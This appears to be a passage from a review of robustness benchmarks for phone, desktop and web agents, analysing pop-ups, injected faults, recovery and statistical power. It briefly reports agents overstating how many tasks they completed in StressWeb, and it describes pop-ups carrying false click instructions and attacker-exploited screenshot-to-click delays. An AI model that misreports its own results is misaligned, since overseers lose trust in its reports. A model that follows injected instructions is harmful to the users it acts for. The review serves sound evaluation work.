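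The remedy is to run every task clean a second time and calculate the RSR between the two clean runs. If that is 80% and the RSR with pop-ups is 65%, only the 15-point difference is evidence that pop-ups do harm. Calculating the RSR only for tasks solved on several clean runs also helps but doesn't remove the problem, because an agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will solve it three times in a row about half the time, and may then fail on the fourth run with or without a pop-up.

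### How many runs and how many tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. From this variation they calculated how many runs per condition one needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level:

| True difference | Runs per condition, at typical variation |
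|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

Most benchmarks for computer-use agents have fewer than 500 tasks, and averages over fewer tasks vary more. If individual tasks are equally unpredictable, the total score on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks would vary about twice as much from run to run as the score on 500 tasks. Detecting a five-point drop would take about six runs per condition instead of two.

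These numbers cover only run-to-run variation on a fixed set of tasks. A tester usually wants to know about similar tasks too, and the choice of tasks adds uncertainty that repetitions can't remove. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two sources of noise. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming questions, two models that each get about half the answers right must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per question. Either pairing the results by question or averaging over many answers to each question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

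Pairing and averaging work well together because they remove different kinds of noise. Pairing cancels differences in task difficulty, since both conditions contain the same tasks, and averaging reduces random variation between runs. Wang expects even larger gains for controlled comparisons between similar models. Comparing an agent with itself, with and without a pop-up, should be a good example.

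Three runs of 100 tasks still aren't equivalent to 300 tasks, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results. The simplest correct method is to average the runs for each task and condition, and then subtract the clean average from the disturbed one. This gives one difference per task. If *s* is the standard deviation of these differences and *N* the number of tasks, then

95% confidence interval ≈ average difference ± 1.96 × s / √N

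*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting paired differences with their standard errors and estimating in advance how large a difference the test can detect. It also gives a formula for related questions, which matters when many tasks use the same app, because one confusing menu can make them all fail. The bootstrap is an alternative to these formulas. It repeatedly draws a random set of tasks from the results and recalculates the difference each time. *Decision-Centric Research* used 10,000 such draws.

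### Floor effects

An agent that solves 4% of clean tasks can lose at most four percentage points, so its absolute drop will look small however badly it handles disturbances. GPT-4o was in this position in GUI-Robust. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% looks much more fragile but is still far more useful.

Using the relative drop doesn't solve the problem. If the weaker agent solves four of 100 tasks, losing two of them by chance is a relative drop of 50%. The χ² formula is unreliable with so few changed tasks, so one should use the exact version of McNemar's test, which calculates the probability directly. Even if the agent lost all four tasks and gained none, the p-value would be 0.125, the same as the probability that four coin tosses all land on the same side. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six losses, even with no gains.

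Low scores also make it hard to tell agents apart. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), 9.5% of the reports from each of two agents and 21.4% of those from a third met experts' standards. A McNemar-type test on the 70 assignments graded for all three showed no significant difference between any two agents.

A small drop is not always a floor effect. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B solved 14 of 44 tasks (31.82%) without interruptions and 13 when pop-ups and similar interruptions appeared, a drop of 2.27 points. Liu and colleagues attribute this small drop to a floor effect, and they rightly warn against reading absolute drops without the clean scores. But the agent's clean score was high enough to fall much further. With so few tasks, the drop may have been small by chance.

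Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues similarly suggest that cosmetic changes barely affected Kimi because its consistency was already low. Kimi had solved about 129 tasks on all three clean runs, and could have failed any of them once the changes were made.

Testers can avoid most floor effects by choosing tasks that the agent usually solves without the disturbance. They should choose these tasks from a separate set of clean runs. If the same runs also serve as the clean baseline, lucky successes will inflate the baseline, and the agent will seem to get worse even if the disturbance has no effect.

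## Interruptions and faults on phones

An interruption on a phone often changes what the agent has to do next. If a low-battery warning appears while the agent is moving a hotel booking, the agent must close the warning, remember the task and continue from the right screen. Several Android benchmarks inject such events into running apps. Nearly every agent succeeds less often when interrupted, but the most harmful events differ between benchmarks, in large part because each benchmark produces its disturbances differently.

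### Dialogs with consequences

D-GARA has 152 tasks in eight widely used apps, including the shopping app JD.com, the social network Weibo and the map app Amap. Chen and colleagues wrote rules for when to interrupt the agent. Under one rule for Amap, a location permission dialog appears if at least three of the words "Drive", "Nearby", "Metro" and "Mine" are on the screen.

If the agent accepts the permission request, the phone opens the settings page, where the agent has to turn the permission on and find its way back. If it refuses, the app closes, so an agent that dismisses every dialog has to reopen the app and start again. But the rules that trigger the dialog depend on the text on the screen, so an agent that reaches its goal through other pages may never see it.

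Interruptions cut the success rate of AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a small model trained to operate phones, from 59.87% to 26.97%, the largest drop among the five agents. It failed 55 tasks that it had solved without interruptions and solved only five that it had failed without them, so chance can't explain the drop. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 69.08% to 46.05%. The success rates of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, larger general-purpose models that are now old, fell much less.

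In these runs, the agents took button positions from the app's interface structure, so the scores mostly reflect how well they chose actions rather than how accurately they located buttons on the screen. When AgentCPM-GUI had to work from screenshots alone, its score fell from 56.58% to 19.74%.

Most dialogs have an easy way out, and agents usually take it. Given a choice between "Install Now" and "Close", they choose "Close". Chen and colleagues therefore also tested dialogs that offered only the harder option, so that the agent had to install the update and then return to its task. They report the robust success rate (RSR) for both kinds of dialog:

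| Dialog | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AgentCPM-GUI-8B |
|---|---|---|
| With a "close" button | 96.15% | 82.35% |
| Without one | 41.27% | 9.30% |

The two rows can't come from the same tasks. For AgentCPM-GUI, the smallest task counts that fit are 14 of 17 with the close button and 4 of 43 without it. Differences between the tasks may therefore explain some of the gap, but it is probably too large for them to explain all of it. If every pop-up in a benchmark has a close button, the benchmark mostly measures whether agents can find the button.

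The average scores also depend on the mix of interruptions. Over 70% of the interruptions in D-GARA concern the network or the phone's resources, such as a low battery. GPT-4o and Gemini handled every permission dialog on tasks they could otherwise solve, but only about 14 of the 152 tasks include such a dialog.

In one run, GPT-4o had typed a search term when the app crashed. It reopened the app and returned to the search page, then pressed "search" without typing the term again. Its history listed the typing as done, but the search bar now held a suggested term. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model relied on its history even though the screen showed otherwise. The agent still needs its history after a crash to know which parts of the task it has finished, so deleting it wouldn't solve the problem.

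### Changed layouts and lost taps

AndroidReality runs AndroidWorld's 116 tasks through a wrapper, a program between the emulator and the agent. Every screenshot and action passes through the wrapper, so Liu and colleagues can disturb either without changing the tasks or checkers. Of the 24 types of disturbance, eight change what the agent sees, ten interrupt the app with an unexpected event such as a message notification, and six interfere with the agent's actions.

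Liu and colleagues tested eight agents and report drops of 13 to 36 points. The 36-point drop is doubtful because it belongs to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, whose clean score of 64.2% came from its developers' paper rather than from a run in the same set-up. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, measured only 29.7% for the same model on a larger set of clean tasks in AndroidWorld, even with three attempts per task. The six agents whose clean scores Liu and colleagues measured themselves lost 13 to 25 points.

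Changes in appearance did the most harm overall in the tests. Agents often tapped where a button would have been in the usual layout, saw that nothing had happened and tapped the same spot again, sometimes dozens of times. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, however, lost the most to interruptions: 26 points, compared with 20 for interference with its actions and 14 for changes in appearance.

The size and shape of the layout seem to matter more than its colors. On a more compact display, the average success rate of six agents fell from 59% to 13%. Dark mode had mixed effects, and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored higher with it. Each comparison uses very few tasks, because each task has only one disturbance and the 24 types average fewer than five tasks each. Message notifications produced the largest average drop, from 73% to 13%, but judging by the published rates, probably only five tasks had them.

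In *VenusBench-Mobile*, Gong, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents on five versions of the same 20 tasks and found a similar difference between layout and color. On average, the agents completed 19% of the tasks on an ordinary phone screen, 19% in dark mode and 11% on a tablet held sideways. The other two versions reworded the instruction or translated it into Chinese.

The best agent, which combined Gemini 3 Pro with a smaller model that located buttons, succeeded in all five versions of only 15% of the tasks. It completed 25% to 35% of the tasks in each version, though Gong and colleagues describe the 15% result as near-zero success under changed conditions. Agents' results also vary between identical runs, so a fair baseline would be five runs of the original version.

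Interference with actions did the least harm to most agents in AndroidReality. Liu and colleagues explain that an agent that sees no change on the screen usually repeats its action, which is the right response to a lost tap. The step limit is also high enough to allow many repeated taps.

The disturbance was also mild. The wrapper dropped each action with 8% probability, so a run of ten actions had a 43% chance of losing none (0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.43). A delayed action arrived only 1.5 seconds late.

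In *MobileBench-OL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a higher rate of faults on real phones and also found that lost actions did little harm. They ran 310 tasks in 12 popular Chinese apps, first without faults and then with a 20% chance of a fault at each step. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 60.97% of the tasks without faults. It did about equally well when the phone ignored actions (60.26%), carried them out repeatedly (60.76%) or loaded pages slowly (60.53%). Only pop-ups lowered its score much, to 41.56%. Each of the four scores with faults covers about 78 tasks.

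The faults also changed which agents did best:

| Agent | Clean tasks | Same tasks with faults |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60.97% | 56.77% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 | 46.45% | 37.42% |
| M3A | 40.65% | 16.45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.61% | 30.97% |
| GPT-4o | 30.32% | 27.10% |

M3A scored about ten points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GPT-4o on the clean tasks but well below both when faults occurred. It completed only 4% of the tasks with pop-ups and was the least reliable of these five agents.

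### A check before every step

Some agents in AndroidReality failed because they treated an interruption as part of the task. GUI-Owl-32B was supposed to record and save an audio clip. When a security warning appeared, it tapped the warning, got stuck in the security settings and never returned to the recording. Other agents closed the interruption correctly but then resumed at the wrong point or declared the task finished.

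Liu and colleagues tried to prevent such failures without retraining the agent. Before every action, the same model looks at the screen and its recent actions and checks

- whether it keeps repeating an action that doesn't work
- whether the last action had the intended effect
- whether a pop-up or other distraction is in the way
- whether the current screen still belongs to the task

If it finds a problem, it gets a narrow instruction and a few steps to fix that problem. For an advertisement, the instruction is to close the ad without following any of its prompts.

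With this module, GUI-Owl-7B failed 50 disturbed tasks instead of 60. It also failed 35 clean tasks instead of 44, so disturbances still caused about 15 additional failures, compared with 16 before. The module seems to have improved the agent in general but hardly made it more robust. Liu and colleagues ran each task only once, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

In MobiBench, by contrast, a self-review step lowered task success. The model had to judge an action before seeing its effect. The questions in AndroidReality's module are mostly about things that have already happened, which may be easier to judge.

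### Errors forced on the agent

Gan and colleagues wanted to test recovery from the agent's own errors as well as from outside events. Their benchmark, AnTrap, has 236 tasks, AndroidWorld's original 116 and 120 new ones in the same environment. It disturbs the agent with ten "traps" in four layers:

- *State* traps change the screen. A pop-up appears, or part of the picture is blurred.
- *Thinking* traps show the agent one misleading screenshot, either an outdated one or one with false labels, such as "Delete" on a "Save" button. The agent's history keeps the conclusions it drew from the false picture.
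- *Action* traps alter what the agent does. A tap lands 20 to 50 pixels off in each direction, turns into a long press or hits "Cancel" instead of "Confirm". The history still lists the action that the agent intended.
- *Round* traps can last for several steps. The phone stops responding, jumps to the home screen or keeps going back a page.

The traps start at random, with a probability of 16% at each step. Every scored run contains exactly one trap, and the researchers repeat any run that ends without one. This probably makes the traps look slightly more harmful than they are, because long, troubled runs are more likely to contain a trap and therefore to be scored. Agents also get 15% more steps than in clean runs, which has the opposite effect.

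Annotators checked that tasks were solvable before and after the trap was added, and that the trap could plausibly occur on a real phone. In the sample they checked, 91% of the tasks met all these conditions, and the researchers revised the rest. People then attempted the tasks themselves. The table compares their success rates with those of two of the 16 models:

| Trap | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GUI-Owl-7B |
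|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 74.2% | 63.1% |
| Pop-up or other interruption | 94.1% | 64.8% | 43.2% |
| Blurred area | 92.4% | 66.1% | 57.6% |
| Outdated screenshot | – | 66.9% | 40.7% |
| False labels | – | 72.0% | 58.9% |
| Misplaced tap | 94.1% | 69.9% | 59.3% |
| Wrong gesture | 93.6% | 67.8% | 55.5% |
| Replaced action | – | 69.5% | 57.2% |
| Unresponsive phone | 93.2% | 63.1% | 42.4% |
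| Jump to another screen | 92.8% | 63.1% | 26.3% |
| Repeated "back" | – | 61.9% | 35.6% |
| Average with traps | 93.4% | 66.5% | 47.7% |

People lost less than one point on average, so impossible tasks can't explain the agents' losses on the traps that people also faced. People attempted only six of the ten traps, but this hardly affects the comparison. On those six, Claude averaged 65.8% and GUI-Owl-7B 47.4%.

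The agents' scores are Pass@3, so they probably understate the harm. Differences of two or three points between traps may also be chance.

An unresponsive phone was among the most harmful traps for both models, whereas lost taps had only a mild effect in AndroidReality. The length of the disturbance may explain the difference. An agent can recover from a single lost tap by repeating it, but AnTrap can ignore every action for up to a quarter of the original step limit. Some agents may also run out of steps, since the longest freezes use up more than the extra 15%. People had little trouble with frozen phones, but they may have needed fewer steps for the rest of the task.

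Models that reasoned in writing before acting started from higher scores but lost about as many points as models that didn't. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 62.7% to 56.6% with written reasoning and from 52.1% to 46.3% without it.

### Forced errors and real ones

An action trap tests whether an agent notices that the screen doesn't match what it meant to do. Agents need this skill on real phones because a tap can miss its target. The trap forces an error so that every agent faces the same kind of fault, whereas a test that relies on natural errors gives careful agents fewer chances to recover.

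Some of the forced errors are artificial, however. A phone may ignore a tap on "Confirm" or register it slightly too low, but it rarely registers a tap on "Cancel" instead. An agent might choose the wrong button, but its history would then list that choice. In AnTrap, the history lists "Confirm" even though "Cancel" was tapped, so the agent has to discover that its history is false.

The forced errors may also be too easy to correct. The agent understood the screen and had the right plan, so it may need only the next screenshot to recover. When an agent makes a real error, the misunderstanding that caused it can persist and lead to another.

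Claude lost only four to six points to the three action traps. Without them, its average with traps would fall from 66.5% to 65.4%, and GUI-Owl-7B's from 47.7% to 43.5%. Including the action traps, which are the most artificial faults in the benchmark, therefore makes both agents look slightly more robust than they would on the other traps alone.

GUI-RobustEval, the benchmark in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, uses errors that agents really made. Its creators collected about 1,500 failed desktop runs by 12 agents on OSWorld. Experts found the action that caused each failure and corrected any unrelated mistakes before it. In the test, a program repeats the run up to and including the error, sometimes with one, three or five further steps, and then hands over to the agent under test. The table shows how often agents still completed the task:

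| Agent | Right after the error | Five steps later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 33.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 39.6% | 23.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 10.4% |

Recovery becomes harder the longer an error goes unnoticed, because the environment moves further from the goal and the history fills up with steps that follow from the mistake. Agents also recovered much less often from bad plans and false beliefs about their progress than from simple execution errors. AnTrap's action traps are closer to execution errors, which supports the suspicion that they are easier to recover from than real errors.

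This method is also partly artificial, because most of the errors came from other agents. The agent under test inherits a mistake that it might never have made, and may spot it more easily than one of its own.

### Stability between milestones

The benchmark GraceBench avoids both problems by observing agents without injecting faults. Its paper, *How GUI Agents Fail*, reports 3,718 runs by 11 models on real phones. The 169 tasks use ten apps, most of them Chinese. The researchers mapped each app's screens and the actions that connect them. AI models then used video of each run to label every step as on the path, stuck, off the path or returning to it, and people checked a sample of the labels.

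Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51.24% contained at least one detour or loop. A benchmark that checked only whether the agent reached certain milestones would have missed these detours and loops.

That share may be somewhat too high. The maps include several routes for each task, but a good route that the researchers missed would count as a detour. Some detours are also harmless, such as opening the wrong menu and closing it again.

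GPT-5.6 Sol completed the most tasks (63.91%) but had the lowest recovery score, which combines how often and how quickly an agent returns to the path after a detour. It recovered from only 56% to 58% of its detours, depending on how detailed the instructions were. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B recovered from over 80% of its detours but completed only 17% to 24% of the tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol's lower recovery score doesn't mean that it is worse at dealing with the same error. It left the path less than half as often as GUI-Owl, and its few errors may have been the difficult ones, while GUI-Owl may have made many small mistakes that were easy to undo. The paper warns that its recovery scores depend on the errors each agent happens to make. It abbreviates "recovery success rate" as RSR, which Chen and colleagues use for an unrelated measure, the robust success rate.

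Agents that recovered quickly succeeded more often. In comparable runs of the same task, agents that returned to the path within three steps completed the task 26% of the time, compared with 13% for those that didn't. The researchers matched the runs by how far the agent had got and when it first went wrong, but couldn't match them by how serious the error was.

### Training on disturbed phones

Gan and colleagues tested whether training makes agents more robust. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent attempts each task several times (eight in this study) and learns from the attempts that score above the group's average. They trained one copy of GUI-Owl-7B on clean tasks and ten more copies, each on tasks with a single type of trap. The training tasks did not overlap with the test tasks.

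| Trap in the test | Before training | After clean training | After training with this trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 69.9% | 69.5% (average of ten copies) |
| Pop-up or other interruption | 43.2% | 45.3% | 54.2% |
| Blurred area | 57.6% | 58.9% | 66.5% |
| Misplaced tap | 59.3% | 62.7% | 67.4% |
| Outdated screenshot | 40.7% | 41.9% | 45.8% |
| Unresponsive phone | 42.4% | 42.8% | 44.9% |
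| Jump to another screen | 26.3% | 27.5% | 29.2% |
| Repeated "back" | 35.6% | 36.0% | 36.4% |

Training on clean tasks made the agent better at those tasks but helped little against traps. Training with pop-ups, blurred areas or misplaced taps raised scores on those traps by eight to eleven points, while training with the traps that can last for several steps raised scores by less than three points. The results were similar for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the other model in the experiment.

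Even the successful training narrowed the gap between GUI-Owl-7B's clean score and its score with pop-ups only from about 20 points to 15, because the clean score also rose. The gap grew for traps that can last several steps. With a jump to another screen, it rose from 37 points to 40.

Gan and colleagues conclude that long traps expose intrinsic limits that practice with traps can't overcome, and they suspect that agents rely too much on the current screen. Another possible explanation is GRPO, because the agent learns nothing from a task when all eight attempts fail and get the same score. This happens most often with the hardest traps.

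Results for a newer model of similar size are also evidence against a fixed limit. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Think's score fell only from 66.1% to 65.3% when the phone kept going back a page, and to 57.2% when the phone jumped to another screen. Some other part of the model's training or design must have helped.

A user needs one agent that can handle any of these traps, but training on all ten together was much less effective. GUI-Owl-7B then scored 46.2% with pop-ups, hardly better than after clean training. Gan and colleagues suggest that each trap appeared too rarely for the agent to learn a response, and that more training examples might help.

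GUI-RobustEval builds training data from recoveries instead of disturbances. An agent first attempts desktop tasks, then new runs start from the points where it went wrong and correct the mistake. The dataset of about 800,000 examples mixes steps from these recoveries with ordinary ones. The resulting model, RoTS-7B, completed 43.5% of the tasks right after an error and 26.7% five steps later. OpenCUA-7B, a model of the same size, fell from 40.7% to 19.0%. The two models differ in more than recovery training, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from it.

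## Interface noise and changing screens on desktop and web

On a desktop, windows overlap, screens lock and web pages rearrange while they load. Three benchmarks run the same tasks with and without disturbances like these, and every agent does worse with them on average. How much worse depends heavily on how the testers built each disturbance. Some disturbances exist only in the screenshot, and others make the task impossible to finish.

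### Nine disturbances on OSWorld

Sun and colleagues applied nine disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, which makes 3,321 disturbed tasks. The best existing agent they tested was UI-TARS-1.5-7B:

| Disturbance | How the testers produce it | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.21% |
| Pop-up | Draw a window on the screenshot | 10.28% |
| Locked screen | Lock the desktop before the task starts | 10.48% |
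| Lower resolution | Shrink the screenshot to half its width and height | 11.69% |
| Second application | Open an unrelated program at the start | 19.25% |
| Minimised windows | Minimise everything at step three | 20.84% |
| No network | Block outside connections with a firewall | 22.02% |
| Accidental click | Click a random button at step three | 22.54% |
| Subtitle | Draw a line of text on the screenshot | 22.75% |
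| Marks | Draw 50 red stars on the screenshot | 23.31% |

The paper's average of 18.74% includes the clean run, and the nine scores from disturbed runs average 18.13%. The pop-up, the locked screen and the lower resolution cause nearly three quarters of the total loss, and all three are doubtful tests of robustness.

Sun and colleagues took their method of drawing pop-ups from a study of attacks on agents. By default, the pop-up covers a quarter of the screen and displays an instruction to click at certain coordinates to install an extension. The pop-up exists only in the picture, so a click can't close it and goes to whatever is underneath. The published algorithm has no step that removes the pop-up, so it apparently stays in view for the whole task. An agent can still succeed by ignoring the pop-up if it doesn't hide anything important. The test therefore measures resistance to a false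 instruction more than the ability to dismiss a dialog.

The resolution is also lowered only in the screenshot. A button at (960, 540) on the real screen appears at (480, 270) in the shrunken image. If the agent answers with the coordinates it sees, the control program has to double them or the click will miss. On a computer with a lower resolution, the same click would hit the button without any conversion. The published algorithm describes the shrinking but not the conversion. The researchers attributed the misplaced clicks to weak grounding, but a missing conversion would produce the same misses.

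When the screen is locked, the agent needs a password, which is in the prompt for general-purpose models but not in the one for UI-TARS models. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved almost as many tasks with the screen locked (7.81%) as with it unlocked (8.11%), whereas UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved fewer than half as many. UI-TARS-1.5-7B could only have guessed the password, which was "password". Some of the tasks it still solved may be ones where the correct answer is to declare the task impossible.

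The firewall makes tasks that need a live website impossible and leaves most spreadsheet tasks unaffected. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost about eight tasks. Roughly 37 OSWorld tasks depend on live web data, and at its clean success rate of 24%, the agent would normally solve about nine of them. Its loss is about what we would expect if the firewall affected only those tasks. General-purpose models could use the password to remove the firewall, though few users would want them to. An agent that noticed the outage and reported it would be behaving well but would still fail the task.

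The five remaining disturbances leave most tasks solvable. Under these five, UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 21.7% of tasks on average, a relative drop of 10%, compared with 25% for all nine disturbances.

Sun and colleagues also built their own agent, which solved 20.15% of tasks with a locked screen. If a second model detects a lock or a lost connection before the task starts, the agent works in a repaired environment, whereas the other agents had to work in the broken one. The researchers also trained their agent on 128 tasks from the benchmark, so its higher scores are weak evidence that the method would help elsewhere.

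The general-purpose models tested in *AgentHijack* were already old when the paper appeared in 2026. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 4% to 8% of the clean tasks, so their scores had little room to fall. GPT-5 solved more than half of OSWorld's tasks in tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. The step limit in *AgentHijack*, which the paper gives as 10 in one place and 15 in others, probably also lowered scores.

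### Everyday clutter on websites and phones

*RealGUINoise* tests newer models. Claude Computer Use runs on Claude Opus 4.8, and the other six agents run on GPT-5.5. The benchmark has 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. For the web tasks, the researchers saved working copies of sites such as Google, the BBC and Amazon and inserted disturbances into the page code. They built the phone disturbances into the source code of five open-source apps. The 42 types of disturbance fall into four groups:

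| Group | What it changes | Relative drop in Pass@3 | Action difference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When information arrives, as with an incoming call | 35.3% | 1.06 |
| Meaning | What the interface seems to say, through misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% | 0.96 |
| Behaviour | How controls respond | 23.1% | 0.80 |
| Appearance | What the agent sees, as with a cookie banner or tiny text | 16.0% | 1.15 |

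The relative drop in tasks solved ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus, a web agent, to 78.6% for AppAgent, a phone agent. No web agent's drop exceeded 42.9%. The two phone agents each solved 14 of the 35 tasks without disturbances, but with disturbances Mobile-Agent-E solved nine and AppAgent solved three. AppAgent's drop is too large to be chance, but Mobile-Agent-E's is not statistically significant, no matter which nine tasks it solved.

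The 35 phone tasks are spread evenly over the five apps and cover seven types of disturbance, so each type probably has about five tasks. The full set is large enough to show that disturbances hurt AppAgent, but five tasks per type are far too few to compare the effect of an incoming call with that of a rotated screen.

The web scores may also come from fewer than the benchmark's 172 tasks. An agent either passes or fails each task, but the WebVoyager agent's Pass@3 scores of 31.3% and 17.9% don't correspond to any whole number of tasks out of 172. They do correspond to 21 and 12 out of 67. The researchers ran each agent only on tasks compatible with it, which may be the reason. If the agents had different tasks, their drops aren't directly comparable.

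The safety score is the share of runs without an unsafe action or outcome, which the researchers defined for each task. With disturbances, Claude Computer Use's score fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the web agents, and AppAgent's fell from 100% to 54.3%. Some disturbances lead to a page announcing that the agent has been hijacked. Clean pages have no such trap, so a high score on them is easy to get. The drop shows how often an agent falls for a trap when one is present, but it is less informative about whether clutter makes agents act unsafely in general.

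As an example of the action difference rate, suppose the agent moves the hotel booking on a clean website in four steps: it opens the list of trips, opens the booking, chooses Saturday and confirms. In the disturbed run, a cookie notice covers the page. The agent closes it, finds the booking through the search bar, opens it from the search results, chooses Saturday and confirms. Closing the notice counts as one insertion. The next two steps count as substitutions because they start or end on different screens from those in the clean run. Three changes to a four-step route give a rate of 3/4, or 0.75.

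An agent that closed the notice and took the original route would still score 0.25, although it did nothing wrong. An agent that opened the booking and then gave up would have two deletions and a rate of 0.5, lower than the rate of the agent that finished the task. The published averages have the same problem. AppAgent had the lowest rate (0.79) and solved few tasks, while Self-Operating Computer had the highest (1.34) and solved the most.

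The ten-step limit probably makes the drops look larger, because an agent that has to wait for a page or close a banner has fewer steps left for the task. Counting the best of three runs makes the drops look smaller. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

GPT-5.5 also judges whether each run succeeded, although it is the model inside six of the seven agents. In a pilot study, it agreed with people on 94.44% of verdicts about task completion and 97.22% of those about safety, which is consistent with 34 and 35 of 36 cases. An error rate of around 5% can't explain the larger drops unless the judge is much stricter with disturbed runs, but a sample this small could easily miss a bias towards agents that use GPT-5.5.

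### One website under six kinds of stress

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, avoided several of these problems. They had AI build ten working websites around 149 tasks, checked the sites by hand and wrote scripts to score the runs. Each task has a clean version and six disturbed ones, so every disturbance affects the same tasks. The agents get up to 100 steps and can read both the screenshot and the page's code. The table shows average scores for eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the number of steps people needed:

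| Condition | Models' score | People's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54% | 7.0 |
| Decoys and clutter in the page's code | 50% | 7.0 |
| Clicks and text entries that fail 35% of the time | 46% | 10.3 |
| Shifted, tilted and resized elements | 46% | 7.0 |
| Pop-ups | 43% | 9.7 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% | 7.8 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26% | 7.7 |

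People scored 100% in every condition, which is good evidence that the disturbed tasks were solvable. The models' scores are the share of checkpoints they passed, so the share of whole tasks they completed is probably lower.

The double-click rule did by far the most harm to all eight models. When the page gave no notice of the rule, a single click only selected the button. People worked this out within a step or so, but the models used 82 to 98 of their 100 steps on average, often repeating an action that had already failed. The notice raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 28.9% to 39.0% but made almost no difference to GLM-4.6V.

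Few websites require a double click, so this result is better evidence of how agents learn a new rule than of how often they would fail online. It is more relevant to desktops, where a single click normally selects a file and a double click opens it.

Bai and colleagues also compared the agents' reports with the results. Even on clean pages, agents reported more successes than they had achieved. Disturbances widened the gap, and in the worst case agents reported completing 5.3 times as many tasks as they had completed.

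### Events between two screenshots

In all three benchmarks, most disturbances are still there when the agent takes its next screenshot. The 149 desktop tasks in DynamicGUIBench, the benchmark by Liu, Pan and colleagues, include events that may already be over by then. The tasks run in OSWorld's environment and cover four situations:

- An error message or warning interrupts the work.
- The task refers to something recent, such as the last setting the user chose.
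- An inbox or list of search results changes, so the right item is no longer in the same place.
- The agent has to react to something in a video, a subtitle or an image.

The best existing agent, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, solved 15.1% of the tasks within 50 steps. OpenAI's o3 solved 8.7% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved 8.1%. On OSWorld's ordinary tasks, the same three models scored 25.8%, 17.2% and 27.2%. Liu, Pan and colleagues don't report results for the same tasks without the hidden events, so some of the difference may come from harder tasks rather than the hidden events.

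Their own agent provides more direct evidence. It records the screen as a video, groups similar frames and gives the model the few frames that seem most relevant. This raised the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B from 15.1% to 17.4%, a gain of three or four tasks. Adding a second model that reviews progress, along with a step that corrects mismatches between plan and action, raised the rate to 22.1%.

The second model was GPT-5.4-mini. When Qwen3-VL-8B reviewed its own work instead, the score dropped to 11.3%, below that of the unaided agent. Much of the improvement therefore came from using a stronger model as the adviser. Supplying the missing frames should have helped more if their absence was the main obstacle, although the program may have picked the wrong frames.

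### Right for the old screen, wrong for the new one

A screen can also change while the model is deciding what to do. Suppose the agent takes a screenshot of the hotel's page and decides to click "Confirm". Before it clicks, an advertisement loads at the top and pushes everything down, so that "Cancel booking" is now where "Confirm" was. The click cancels the booking, even though the agent read the screenshot correctly and chose the right button.

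*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between an agent's screenshot and its action. On ten OSWorld tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 6.51 seconds (range 3.18 to 13.23). Other work repeats the figure of 6.5 seconds from this experiment, which tested only one model on one virtual machine. In a later experiment with the same model on a simple checkout page, the average was 4.06 seconds.

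A click is stale if its coordinates lie on the intended element when the agent takes the screenshot but on a different element when the click arrives. Xu studies attackers who exploit the delay between the two, but the definition also covers accidents. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) traces the problem in browsers to the lack of a single operation that both checks the page and acts on it. Scripts, timers and network responses keep changing the page, and the browser handles the agent's click like any other input.

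If changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, the chance of at least one during a delay of Δ seconds is

1 − e^(−λΔ)

If a page changes once a minute and an agent acts 6.51 seconds after observing it, there is about a 10% chance that the page changes before any given action, and a 66% chance that this happens at least once in ten actions. Most changes won't move the target, so the share of clicks that land in the wrong place would be much lower. For a person who clicks within half a second of looking, the chance of a change before each action is below 1%.

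A simple remedy is to take another screenshot just before the click and cancel the action if the screen has changed. Xu found that this adds less than a tenth of a second. In 30 ordinary runs on a quiet desktop, it never cancelled an action by mistake. But the check cancels the action when 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area change, so a playing video could block the agent indefinitely.

Most benchmarks can't detect clicks based on an outdated screenshot because they time disturbances by the agent's steps instead of by a clock. In *AgentHijack*, the accidental click comes at step three, and the agent gets a new screenshot before its next decision. The agent can take a minute to decide without missing a change, so this kind of environment doesn't lower a model's score for being slow.

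*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) assumes that in most computer use the screen stays the same while the agent thinks. A spreadsheet does, but a page that is still loading, a busy inbox or a ticket sale keeps changing. How much the agent's thinking time matters therefore depends on which of these it has to use.

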